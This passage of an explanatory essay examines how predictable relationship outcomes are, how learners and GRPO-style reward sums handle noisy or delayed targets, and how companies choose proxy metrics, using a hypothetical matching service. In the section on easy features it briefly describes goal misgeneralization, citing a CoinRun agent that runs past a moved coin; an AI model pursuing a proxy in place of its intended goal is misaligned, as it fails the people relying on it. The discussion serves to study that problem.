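Nikos-Rose (2022) adds in *Young adults turn crushes into love, study suggests*, a university account of the same research, that outsiders rated photographs of the potential partners and these ratings were unrelated to the students' interest. Popularity may matter less once people know each other. But the students had picked these people themselves, so the data excluded anyone they found unappealing. The study also has no answers from the potential partners, so it could not test whether the traits of both people together would have predicted more.

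### Established couples

There is much more data on couples. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples followed for 14 months on average. People's judgments of their own relationship explained up to 45 percent of the variance in their satisfaction at the start of a study and up to 18 percent at the end. The most reliable predictors were how committed people thought their partner was, how much they appreciated their partner, sexual satisfaction, how satisfied they thought their partner was, and conflict.

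Individual traits, such as depression or a fear of being abandoned, explained up to 21 percent of the variation at the start and 12 percent at the end. Once the models had a person's own judgments of the relationship, these traits and the partner's reports added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that traits affect satisfaction through what happens in the relationship, which people's own judgments already cover. If particular combinations of two people's traits had large further effects, the models with both partners' answers should have done better.

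People answered both sets of questions at the same time, so the 45 percent is not a forecast. Someone who says "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life" is close to saying that they are satisfied. The researchers left out trust, intimacy, love and passion for this reason, and the share fell further when they removed eight more variables. The 18 percent is a forecast, but a better one may be possible because the models could not use people's satisfaction at the start, an obvious predictor of their satisfaction a year later.

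Changes in satisfaction were again nearly unpredictable, with no model explaining more than 5 percent of the variance. Noise is part of the reason. Suppose 15 percent of the variance in each satisfaction score is noise, and people's true satisfaction correlates 0.8 between two surveys. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what is stable but keeps the noise from both, so noise makes up nearly half of the variance in the measured change. A perfect forecaster could still explain the other half, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as later events or information that the questionnaires did not collect.

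The results also hold beyond well-off students. More than half of the couples came from a project that deliberately recruited people on low incomes, and the pattern there was the same. But all the samples were from Western countries, and 99.4 percent of the relationship measures were self-reports. Recordings of couples talking to each other might contain signs of change that neither partner has noticed.

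### Before a break-up

Separation is easier to define than satisfaction, and avoiding it is close to the goal of a service that wants its couples to last. Arpino, Le Moglie and Mencarini (2022), in *What Tears Couples Apart*, analyzed 2,038 married or cohabiting couples from a German survey that questions the same households every year. The survey followed the couples for about twelve years on average, and more than 900 separated. The best predictors were each partner's life satisfaction and the woman's share of the housework.

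*Machine learning model analyzes why couples break up* (Mencarini, 2023) reports an accuracy of 70 percent for machine learning and 50 percent for traditional regression, but doesn't define accuracy. It may mean the chance that, of two couples, the model gives the higher risk to the one that separates first. If so, 70 percent is useful but modest, and the regression did no better than guessing. Accuracy probably doesn't mean the share of couples classified correctly, because about 44 percent of the couples separated, so predicting that every couple would stay together would have been right 56 percent of the time, more often than the regression.

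The method found some combinations that mattered. According to Bocconi University, where Mencarini works, relationships were more stable when the woman was more satisfied, provided the man was also satisfied. If he was dissatisfied, the risk of separation was higher when her satisfaction exceeded a certain point. The researchers found no such combinations for personality. More extraverted men were more likely to separate whatever their partner was like. As with the speed dates, a person's traits had some predictive value, but the models could not detect any in the pairing of two people's traits.

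Satisfaction also falls before many separations. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Transition point in romantic relationships signals the beginning of their end* (2025) reports on Janina Bühler and Ulrich Orth's study of 11,295 people in Germany, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands. Among people who later separated, satisfaction declined slowly at first, sometimes for years, then dropped steeply starting 7 to 28 months before the end. The partner who ended the relationship became dissatisfied earlier. A comparison group who stayed together did not show the steep drop, and Bühler concludes that couples who reach that drop are bound to separate.

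That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Bühler and Orth started from separations that had already happened and looked back, whereas a forecaster starts from a drop in satisfaction without knowing what will follow. Average satisfaction among people who stayed together can be smooth even if some of them went through a bad year and recovered. Suppose 30 of 1,000 couples will separate within a year, and 80 percent of those have had a steep drop, compared with 10 percent of the others. Then 24 of the couples with a steep drop will separate within the year, and 97, or about four in five, will not. A drop would still be a good reason to offer help.

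### When useful information appears

From the first date until a couple is established, the most useful predictors describe how one person experiences another: chemistry after a date, whether interest seems mutual, and whether a partner seems committed. This information doesn't exist until the two people have met, so a service doesn't have it when choosing whom to introduce, however long its questionnaire. A service that asks members about their first date could use the answers to decide whether to encourage a second.

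The researchers measured different outcomes, so the figures of 0 and 45 percent don't show a simple rise in predictability as a relationship develops. The 0 percent refers to compatibility alone, while the 45 percent refers to satisfaction as a whole, including the part that comes from being a generally contented person. The high figures also come from questions that people answered at the same time as they reported the outcome. Forecasts of later feelings explained at most 10 percent of the variance for potential partners and 18 percent for couples, a much smaller increase.

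None of these studies tests whether a service could predict a lasting relationship between strangers. In 2017, Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had questioned people before they met and followed them until they were established couples. Two people who feel little after four minutes might still be happy together for decades if they had a reason to keep meeting. To separate compatibility from the traits of each partner, researchers would also have to follow the same people through several relationships.

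Dating apps have enough users for such a study, and their records of what people did could replace some of the self-reports. But recent research with their data looks at earlier outcomes. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) evaluates recommendations on the app CoupLink by predicted likes and dates. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) uses data from a Japanese platform with millions of members to estimate how the number of matches a person gets affects whether they keep using the platform. Neither paper follows couples after they leave the app, so neither can show whether anything known beforehand predicts which couples will last.

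## What a learner does with a target it cannot predict

Suppose the matching service trains a model on lasting relationships anyway. It waits three years, collects the answers to its questionnaire and fits the model to estimate from two profiles whether the pair will stay together. The training objective does not include messages or time spent in the app. If learners drift toward predictable stand-ins for their target by themselves, this model should still end up favoring engagement.

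### Scores shrink toward the average

Many such models learn by minimizing squared error, so a well-trained one outputs E[Y|X], the average outcome for pairs with the same inputs X. Minimizing log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, leads to the same prediction. Other measures lead to different ones. For example, if every pair has roughly a 10 percent chance of lasting, a model that maximizes the share of correct yes-or-no answers will predict failure for all of them.

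The lower the predictive ceiling, the less the ideal scores vary. Their standard deviation is the outcome's standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the ceiling. If 10 percent of pairs last, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3. With a ceiling of 0.01, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, so about two-thirds of pairs score between 7 and 13 percent. With a ceiling of 0, every pair scores 10 percent. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage.

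The smaller the sample, the further the estimate should be pulled toward the overall average. Suppose the service has introduced 20 pairs of beekeepers and 4 of the pairs lasted, a rate of 20 percent. If true rates for shared hobbies vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance between hobbies is 0.0009, while the noise variance in an average of 20 pairs is 0.09/20, or 0.0045. The best estimate gives the beekeepers' own rate a weight of 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0045), or one-sixth, and the 10 percent average the remaining five-sixths, which comes to 11.7 percent.

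Nothing in this procedure leads the model to predict engagement. If the profiles include how many messages each member usually sends, the model will use that number only as far as it helps predict lasting relationships. A model trained on messages would look more impressive, because its scores would vary widely and often be right. When lasting relationships are hard to predict, the model trained on them gives less informative scores, but it does not start predicting messages instead.

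Shrinkage can still cause trouble when a service adds scores together. Suppose it ranks profiles by predicted relationships plus predicted messages, each measured in standard deviations of the outcome. If the models reach an R² of 0.01 for relationships and 0.25 for messages, the predictions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. If the predictions are uncorrelated, messages account for 0.25/0.26, or 96 percent, of the variance in the sum, despite the equal weights. The resulting ranking is correct if the service values both outcomes equally for their own sake, because its choice of profiles makes more difference to messages. But if the service included messages only as a sign of good relationships, the formula is wrong.

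### The ranking follows what is predictable

Sorting profiles by score ignores how far apart the scores are. A profile with a score of 10.1 percent ranks above one with 10.0 percent, just as a profile with 30 percent would. Very weak predictability can therefore determine the whole order.

In the speed-dating data, one person's desire for another was the sum of an overall average, the rater's readiness to be attracted, the other person's popularity and the pair's compatibility. A model that cannot predict compatibility can use only the first three. Of these, only popularity differs between the men on Ana's list, so the model ranks them by popularity.

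Suppose that Ana's ratings average one point above the overall mean of 5 and those of another member, Ruth, half a point below it. Ben is half a point more popular than average and Carl 0.2 points less. Even if the model knows all four of these numbers exactly, it gets Ruth's order wrong:

| | Predicted desire for Ben | Predicted desire for Carl | Actual desire for Ben | Actual desire for Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
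| Ana | 6.5 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Ruth | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Joel and colleagues' figures for the 2007 students give a rough estimate of what such a ranking achieves. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on the nine-point scale. Popularity made up 22.5 percent of their variance, so its standard deviation was 0.9. Predicted and actual popularity correlated at 0.26, so well-scaled predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of twelve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Putting the man with the highest prediction first would therefore gain Ana about 0.4 points over a random choice. Knowing each man's popularity exactly would gain her 1.5 points. Also knowing compatibility exactly, which made up 32.1 percent of the variance in women's ratings of men, would raise the gain to about 2.3 points.

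A ranking that helps Ana may not help the members as a group, since every woman gets the same one. Suppose the service introduces each man to only one woman. The woman's expected desire in each pair is the sum of one number for her and one for the man, so the women's total is the same however the service pairs them. The ranking can therefore be right for each user and still add nothing overall. Popularity could help the group in other ways. For example, if a match requires two independent yeses, introducing popular people to each other produces more matches.

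In a real service, popularity determines the ranking only among candidates who are already similar in age, location and other traits that a model can learn to match. An outsider who saw only the resulting lists could easily mistake the model for one trained to maximize swipes.

Spotify, the audio streaming company, had a similar problem with new podcasts. As Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, explain, its system ranked shows that a user had never heard by

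score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening in the 60 days after trying it.

The second factor expresses the long-term goal. But a newly released show did not yet have 60 days of data, so the system used the same fixed value for every such show, and the order of new shows depended only on the chance that the user would try them. Suppose 10 percent of users would try one new show and listen on 4 days, while 6 percent would try another and listen on 10 days. The second show is better because it averages 0.6 days of listening per user, compared with 0.4 for the first. With a fixed value of 6 days for both, however, the system would rank the first show higher, with a score of 0.6 to the second's 0.36.

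### How many cases a weak signal needs

Many systems learn by trial and error instead of from old records. They try an action, receive a number called a reward, and make well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of messages, which arrive quickly and vary little by chance, and lasting relationships, which arrive late and vary a great deal. The gradient, which is the direction in which the learner adjusts itself, is on average

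w₁ × (gradient of expected messages) + w₂ × (gradient of expected relationships).

Random noise makes individual steps inaccurate, but it does not bias their average toward messages. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it, the learner could find the best policy for the sum as written.

With limited data, the size of each effect matters. Suppose the learner tries two options n times each, the outcome has standard deviation σ, and the true difference between the options is Δ. The observed difference has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires Δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

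n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ² cases per option.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 cases per option to detect, and an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000, a hundred times as many. With 400 cases per option, a learner would almost always pick the better option if the effect were 0.2, but only 61 percent of the time if it were 0.02. When two options are equally common, the choice between them explains a share R² = Δ²/4σ² of the variance, so the learner needs about 4/R² cases of each.

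Until a learner has enough cases, its choices depend on how it treats noise. Suppose rule A for choosing profiles raises messages by 0.2 standard deviations and rule B raises lasting relationships by 0.02. The service weights a standard deviation of relationships 20 times as heavily as one of messages, so B is worth 0.4 and A is worth 0.2. After 400 cases of each rule, a learner that adds up the weighted rewards will choose B 56 percent of the time. This is close to chance because the learner has hardly learned anything, not because it has drifted toward messages.

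A more cautious learner estimates the two effects separately and shrinks each one according to its noise, as in the case of the beekeepers. If it expects effects of about the sizes given here, it will on average credit the rules as follows:

| Cases per rule | Credit to A for messages | Credit to B for relationships | Better rule by this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.03 | A |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | about even |
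| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.36 | B |

This learner favors messages at first, for good statistical reasons, but starts to favor relationships after about 5,000 cases. If the engineers stop after 400 cases, or if most of the relationship data won't arrive for another three years, the service is left with rule A, even though nobody chose messages as the goal. Finite data and early stopping cause this kind of drift.

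### Which reward a language model learns first

Developers of language models often add rewards together, for example one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. In a standard method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards and computes

advantage = (answer's total reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

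Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that whichever reward varies most can dominate the advantage, even when the developers meant the other rewards to count.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) proposed standardizing each reward separately before adding them, and compared this with standardizing the sum on 40,000 competition math problems. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With either method, a small model reached nearly the full score for length within about the first 100 of 500 training steps. Its correctness fell during those steps and recovered only later.

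The researchers then tried to give correctness priority in a larger model by reducing the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard math contest, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate standardization, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Before training, the model had scored 55.4 percent with 85.6 percent of answers too long, so training on the plain sum of rewards had lowered its accuracy.

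These experiments only partly test the argument about noise. Correctness in math is hard to achieve but easy to check, and some of the loss is a real trade-off, because hard problems often need long answers. Difficulty also slows learning separately from noise. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of GRPO to derive that, with accurate rewards, the speed of improvement is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the chance of a wrong answer. By this formula, a model that succeeds half the time improves nearly five times as fast as one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

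Models sometimes learn a substantive reward before a superficial one. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format and a reward from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool correctly. The correctness reward leveled off by step 25 to 30, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had nearly stopped rising. This is likely because correctness could change the total reward six times as much as format could. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the same task without dividing by the standard deviation, it learned correctness but never the format, and none of its test outputs had the right structure. The order in which a model learns the rewards seems to depend on how much each can change the total and how often the model earns it.

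Some newer methods adjust the reward weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the maximum reward that the model already receives and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 1, a length reward at 90 percent of its maximum keeps a tenth of its weight, and a correctness reward at 40 percent keeps six-tenths. The method improved correctness over separate standardization in 12 of 15 math comparisons, although the main comparisons used only one training run per configuration. Another method, by He and colleagues, weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. This raised tool-calling accuracy under GRPO from 32.6 to 33.5 percent in a smaller model and had almost no effect in a larger one.

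Neither method suits a target whose highest achievable value is low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distance from the maximum differs from room for improvement. If about 10 percent of relationships last regardless of what the service does, that reward will always be 90 percent below its maximum and will keep nearly all its weight, although it is mostly noise. The other method has the same problem, because an outcome with a 10 percent success rate has a standard deviation three times its mean even when every option is equally good.

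### Random errors and predictable errors

Rad and colleagues tested noise directly by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while a simulated checker made random mistakes. They describe the checker by

J = share of correct programs it accepts − share of incorrect programs it accepts.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, it solved these shares:

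| J | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

In the theory, noise changes only the speed of learning as long as J is positive. A checker with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as a noiseless one to bring the model to the same point. The results fit the theory, but training stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

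The theory also describes only the average path of learning, and sampling error makes learning harder when J is small. The expected difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect program is J, and the standard deviation of the reward is at most 0.5, so the sample-size formula gives up to 4/J² cases of each. That is about 44 at J = 0.3 but 10,000 at J = 0.02.

Rad and colleagues compare the effect of small samples to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. Some kinds of answer become more common by chance and others disappear, with no preferred direction. A kind that has disappeared cannot return, because the model no longer tries it. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the theory, a learner with this penalty and a reward of J = 0 settles exactly where it started, so its behavior reflects its earlier training,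 whatever the new reward was meant to encourage.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Earlier researchers had reported that language models learn math almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data and found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. With these removed, training on wrong answers gave accuracy 8 to 10 percent lower than training on correct ones, which was no better than rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box. Training on random numbers as answers left the model worse than before training.

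These results are compatible with those of Rad and colleagues. On a question with a wrong answer key, a correct answer earns nothing and some wrong answer earns the reward, so J is negative for that question. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong labels from the same kind of model that they trained, so the labels were mistakes the model already tended to make. The model earned 149 percent more reward on average with these labels, while its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss of accuracy to this loop, in which training reinforces the model's existing errors.

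Ordinary human mistakes do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 exercises in turning questions into database queries and corrected the 372 that were faulty. Five models trained on the original exercises were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

A model trained only on the target can still learn to favor engagement if the errors in its labels vary with engagement. Suppose 10 percent of couples last among both heavy and light users of the matching service, but 40 percent of heavy users answer the three-year questionnaire and only 10 percent of light users do. If the service records silence as failure, its data will show success rates of 4 percent for heavy users and 1 percent for light users, and a model trained on these records will score heavy users four times as high. More data will make these estimates more precise but won't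 correct them, because the error is in the labels. Leaving out the couples who did not answer solves the problem in this example, but not if staying together raises the response rate by a larger factor among heavy users than among light users.

### Delay, value estimates and easy features

When outcomes are delayed, a learner that waits for them has less data to use, because it learns nothing from cases still in progress. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with listening records for 200 podcasts. The target was the number of days, out of the first 60, on which a new listener played the show. One learner waited for the full count, while another used only whether the listener came back on the second day. The learner that waited did no better than the other until day 60, then improved while the other kept making poor choices. But when the researchers replaced one show every day, to mimic new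 releases, the learner that waited never gained an advantage, because each show was close to being replaced by the time it had learned about it.

When outcomes are delayed, a common approach is to train a second model, called a value model, to estimate the eventual outcome from the current situation, and have the system learn from those estimates. But the value model has to predict the same unpredictable outcome, so its estimates also shrink toward the average. If it predicts a weighted sum of messages and relationships, most of the variation in its estimates may concern messages. The learner then receives a quick, clear signal about messages and an almost constant one about relationships. Averaging over many cases reduces the noise in real outcomes, but it cannot restore differences that the value model has left out.

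Models also learn some features faster than others, even with plenty of data. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs that learns by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), the error in the weight on each input shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is the number of steps, η the step size and λ the variance of the input. An input with a variance of 0.01 takes 100 times as many steps to learn as one with a variance of 1, so if training stops early, the model will rely mainly on the higher-variance input. When two inputs carry overlapping information, the model at first uses mostly the faster one to fit what they share, which leaves less error to drive learning about the slower one. Engineers can put the inputs of a linear model on the same scale, but a neural network builds its own internal features, and some will still be easier to learn than others.

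This tendency matters most when an easy feature and the target are correlated in training but not afterward. AI researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than its training goal. In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right.

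The matching service could have the same problem if couples who write long messages also tend to last. If it then introduces a tool that drafts messages, message length will no longer be a good predictor of whether a couple lasts, but the model will still favor people who send long messages. A noisy target makes this mistake harder to notice, because each couple provides so little evidence about which feature matters. More data from before the tool existed would not help much, because the model needs examples of couples who write long messages but break up, or who last without writing them.

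### More data, less noise and earlier evidence

More data solves the problem of random noise, and the sample-size formula gives the amount needed, but reducing the noise often takes fewer resources. If information from before an experiment explains a share R² of the variance in the outcome, experimenters can subtract the predicted part and need only 1 − R² times as many cases. An R² of 0.5 halves the sample, but an R² of 0.03, the median for the outcomes of 15-year-olds, reduces it by only 3 percent, so the method helps least where the target is hardest to predict. Comparing options for the same user removes differences between users, just as GRPO removes differences between questions by comparing answers to the same question. In the speed-dating data, differences between users made up only 12 to 14 percent of the variance. Averaging several reports of the same outcome can help more when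 much of the noise comes from measurement.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to learn from unfinished cases, which they call progressive feedback. Their algorithm estimates each podcast's 60-day result and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both every day. If someone plays a show on four of the first ten days, that is evidence about the full 60, though weaker than a complete record. In the simulations, the algorithm also explored by drawing a plausible value for each show from the current estimates and recommending the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain estimates still had a chance of being recommended.

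The day-two learner treats early behavior as the goal. The progressive learner uses early behavior only to the extent that it predicted the final result in past data, and corrects itself as data from later days arrive. In the simulation with a fixed set of shows, the progressive learner did only slightly worse than a hypothetical learner that saw all 60 days at once. When shows kept changing, its cumulative loss from poor choices was less than half that of either alternative.

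Spotify then tested the method in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions of the system were optimized for the same 60-day result, but only one learned from unfinished cases. For recently released shows, that version increased 60-day listening per recommendation by more than 50 percent, whether measured in minutes or in days. Across all shows, minutes rose by more than 10 percent and days by 7 percent, while the short-term measure, new shows tried per recommendation, fell slightly. The tested version ranked shows by its best estimates and did not explore deliberately, so the gain came from better estimates of the long-term result.

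The method works only if early behavior helps predict the final outcome. Zhang and colleagues measure this with V, the amount of information that unfinished cases add to what finished cases already show about an option's average result. Their upper bound on the expected loss is proportional to e^(−V), so a V of 0.7 halves the bound, and a V of 0 leaves the learner no better off than if it had waited for the cases to finish.

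The algorithm also needs an estimate of how early and late behavior are related, which Spotify learned from complete records of older shows. When the researchers replaced this estimate with uninformative starting assumptions, the advantage over waiting disappeared. To learn from first dates in this way, a matching service would first have to follow some of its couples for three years. It would then have to keep checking later couples, in case the link between a good first date and a lasting relationship changed.

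## Why builders choose measures that respond quickly

Builders often replace the target with a faster-responding proxy before training starts, because every few weeks they have to decide whether their latest change was an improvement. The learning system itself does not need a proxy if it has enough data and accurate records of the target.

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how large technology companies usually decide whether to launch a change. A team of engineers, data scientists and product managers builds an idea and tests it on a small share of users for one or two weeks. Users are assigned at random, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the change itself. If the results look promising, a launch review decides whether everyone gets the new version. Companies call the outcome they most want to improve their north star metric, and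 ideally the launch decision would depend on it alone.

*Evaluating for the Long Term*, by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants all agreed that their companies put long-term business results first, and that ordinary experiments are too short to observe them. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000.

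Noise is as much of an obstacle as delay. Suppose a new way of choosing profiles raises the share of the matching service's members who find a lasting relationship from 10 to 10.1 percent. By the usual sample-size formula, the service would need about 1.4 million members on each version to detect this, and would have to wait three years. If the same change raises messages by 0.02 standard deviations, the service could detect that with 40,000 members on each version in two weeks. A team that looked only at relationships would get an unclear result from almost every test.

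Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, estimated the reliability of 70 metrics across 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between experiments instead of sampling error. The intended outcome, or north star, was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Even over this short period, profit had a reliability of 0.10, the lowest of all the metrics, although the typical experiment had more than two million customers on each version. The median for the other 69 metrics was 0.76. The margin of error for profit's reliability includes zero, so the measured differences in profit could be entirely sampling error.

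### Sensitivity and agreement

A metric's *sensitivity* is how readily it shows a difference between two versions of a product, relative to its noise. Product teams select metrics for responsiveness, whether or not they are predictable. Predictability helps sensitivity by reducing the noise, but a predictable metric can still be unresponsive. A teenager's height, for example, is easy to predict, but no change to an app will affect it. The number of messages a member sends tomorrow may be hard to predict, yet a larger "send" button could raise the average at once.

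Zito and colleagues studied more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. Their long-term goal metric was daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day. Each experiment ran for 30 days, and they treated the effect over the last seven days as the long-term effect. They measured a metric's sensitivity by how often experiments had a statistically significant effect on it, and its agreement with the long-term goal by how strongly the short-term effects on it correlated with the long-term effects on daily active users.

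Across 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to have lower agreement. The short-term count of daily users had the best agreement and the lowest sensitivity.

The researchers then built proxies as weighted averages of several metrics. A set of weights is *Pareto optimal* if no other set improves either sensitivity or agreement without reducing the other. To find such sets, they divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and searched each band for the weights with the highest agreement. A team then uses its judgment to pick one of the resulting proxies.

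The researchers tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. When the long-term effect on daily users was significant, the proxy detected it 72 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the short-term count. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, though in other analyses the researchers have seen this happen in less than 1 percent of experiments.

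These are good results, but the researchers checked the proxy's direction only in experiments where the long-term effect was large enough to detect. The proxy matters most in the other experiments, where nobody can check individual decisions. For those, the researchers report only that launches with good proxy results increased the number of daily users on average. The study measured "long-term" effects in the fourth week, and its goal was product use, so it offers no evidence on whether users were better off.

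The search for a proxy also affected what the algorithms learned. Some metrics correlated with the north star but were too narrow to include in the final proxy, so the company added them directly to its machine-learning systems. Zito and colleagues report that several launches that followed improved the long-term user experience. A team can thus end up training its systems on a measure it first considered for judging experiments.

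### Why the best proxy depends on sample size

The team in the launch review sees only a noisy estimate of a proxy's effect, while what it wants to know is the true effect on the target. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) therefore define proxy quality as the correlation between the two. If the noise is independent of the true effects, this equals

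quality = (correlation between true effects on proxy and target) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on proxy).

The ratio increases with agreement and decreases with noise. Because noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, the best proxy for a small experiment may be a poor choice for a large one.

Suppose the matching service is willing to wait three years for each result, so that only noise matters. Its changes typically raise or lower the share of members who find lasting relationships by about 0.09 percentage points. With 10,000 members on each version, the noise variance in this measured effect is 24 times the variance of the true effects. For messages, the noise variance is only a quarter of the variance of the true effects, but those effects correlate at only 0.5 with the effects on relationships. The quality of messages is therefore 0.5/√1.25,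 or 0.45, compared with 1/√25, or 0.20, for the direct measurement, so counting messages is the better guide to how a change affects lasting relationships.

If true effects and noise follow normal distributions centered on zero, a measured effect has the same sign as the true effect on the target with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. The service can also combine the two measured effects, with the weights that give the highest quality. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the results are:

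| Members on each version | Right sign from relationships | Right sign from messages | Right sign from best blend | Weight of relationships in blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56% | 65% | 66% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 66% | 73% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 67% | 86% | 86% |

The weights apply to effects measured in standard deviations of the true effects. In the smallest experiment, the noise makes it right to give relationships 8 percent of the weight, even though they are the service's only goal. But messages can never do better than 67 percent, no matter how large the experiment is, because their effects are only loosely correlated with those on relationships.

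*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) analyzes 15 Netflix experiments, which tested 50 new versions in total, from a program that aims to increase "plays" and uses "clicks" as a proxy. The measured effects on clicks varied about 12 times as much as their typical standard error, while those on plays varied only twice as much as theirs. Chou estimates that experiments with fewer than about 2 million users on each version should ignore plays. In a blend of the two metrics, clicks should get 52 percent of the weight at 5 million users, the typical size, and only about 10 percent at 25 million. The blend did better than either metric alone at every size, and clicks alone did better than plays alone.

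Chou also derives that teams with good proxies should run more and smaller experiments. But the target deserves the least weight in small experiments, so a company that follows both pieces of advice could give its target very little influence over launches, even though each step was reasonable.

More data can also make a fixed proxy riskier. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the north star metric. Using only the proxy to decide what to launch led to more launches of these changes as experiments grew, because larger samples made it easier to detect effects on the proxy that did not improve the north star metric.

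Real proxies can be weak even after careful selection. Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments with roughly 1 million to 100 million users each. Their best combination of three expert-chosen metrics had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. If the normal model is right, a quality of 0.30 means the measured effect has the right sign in about 60 percent of experiments. Many of the wrong signs will come from changes with tiny effects, where a mistake matters little.

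### Checking a proxy against a noisy target

To choose a good proxy, a team needs to know how a change's effect on the proxy relates to its effect on the target. The team must estimate that relationship from the same noisy measurements of the target that led it to seek a proxy.

Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose the matching service compares two identical versions of its app. If by chance one group contains more enthusiastic members, that group will send more messages and form more relationships. The two metrics will seem to agree, although the service changed nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that, for many of their metrics, the chance error in the proxy had a correlation of about 0.6 with the chance error in the long-term outcome. They used a statistical model to separate these errors from the true effects.

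Provenzano instead splits each experiment's customers into random halves and compares the proxy's effect in one half with the north star's effect in the other. The two halves have independent errors, so any remaining agreement should reflect true effects. When Provenzano used the same customers to make each decision and to measure its result, the apparent benefit of the simplest method for choosing proxies rose from 0.25 to 0.56. Google's agreement figures may also be too high, because the researchers measured both metrics on the same users.

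But removing the shared error can make the choice of proxy worse. In simulations based on Zalando's data, uncorrected correlations ranked pairs of candidate proxies correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a method that removed all the shared error and rescaled the result. At Zalando, metrics closely tied to profit among individual customers also tended to have effects that agreed with effects on profit, so the shared error contained useful information. Removing it narrowed the gaps between good and bad proxies but left most of the noise.

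How well clicks stand in for purchases depends on the product. Customers who click more tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and reduce purchases. A company that tests many such headlines can compare their effects on clicks with their effects on purchases. It would get a more accurate comparison by removing the sampling error that the two estimates share because they come from the same customers.

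### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers and economists call a proxy for a final outcome a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates when no experiment has run long enough to observe the final outcome. They use the experiment to estimate how the treatment affects the surrogates, and older records to estimate how the surrogates relate to the final outcome. A person's surrogate index is the average final outcome among people in the older records with the same surrogate values and background characteristics. The estimated long-term effect is the treatment's effect on this index.

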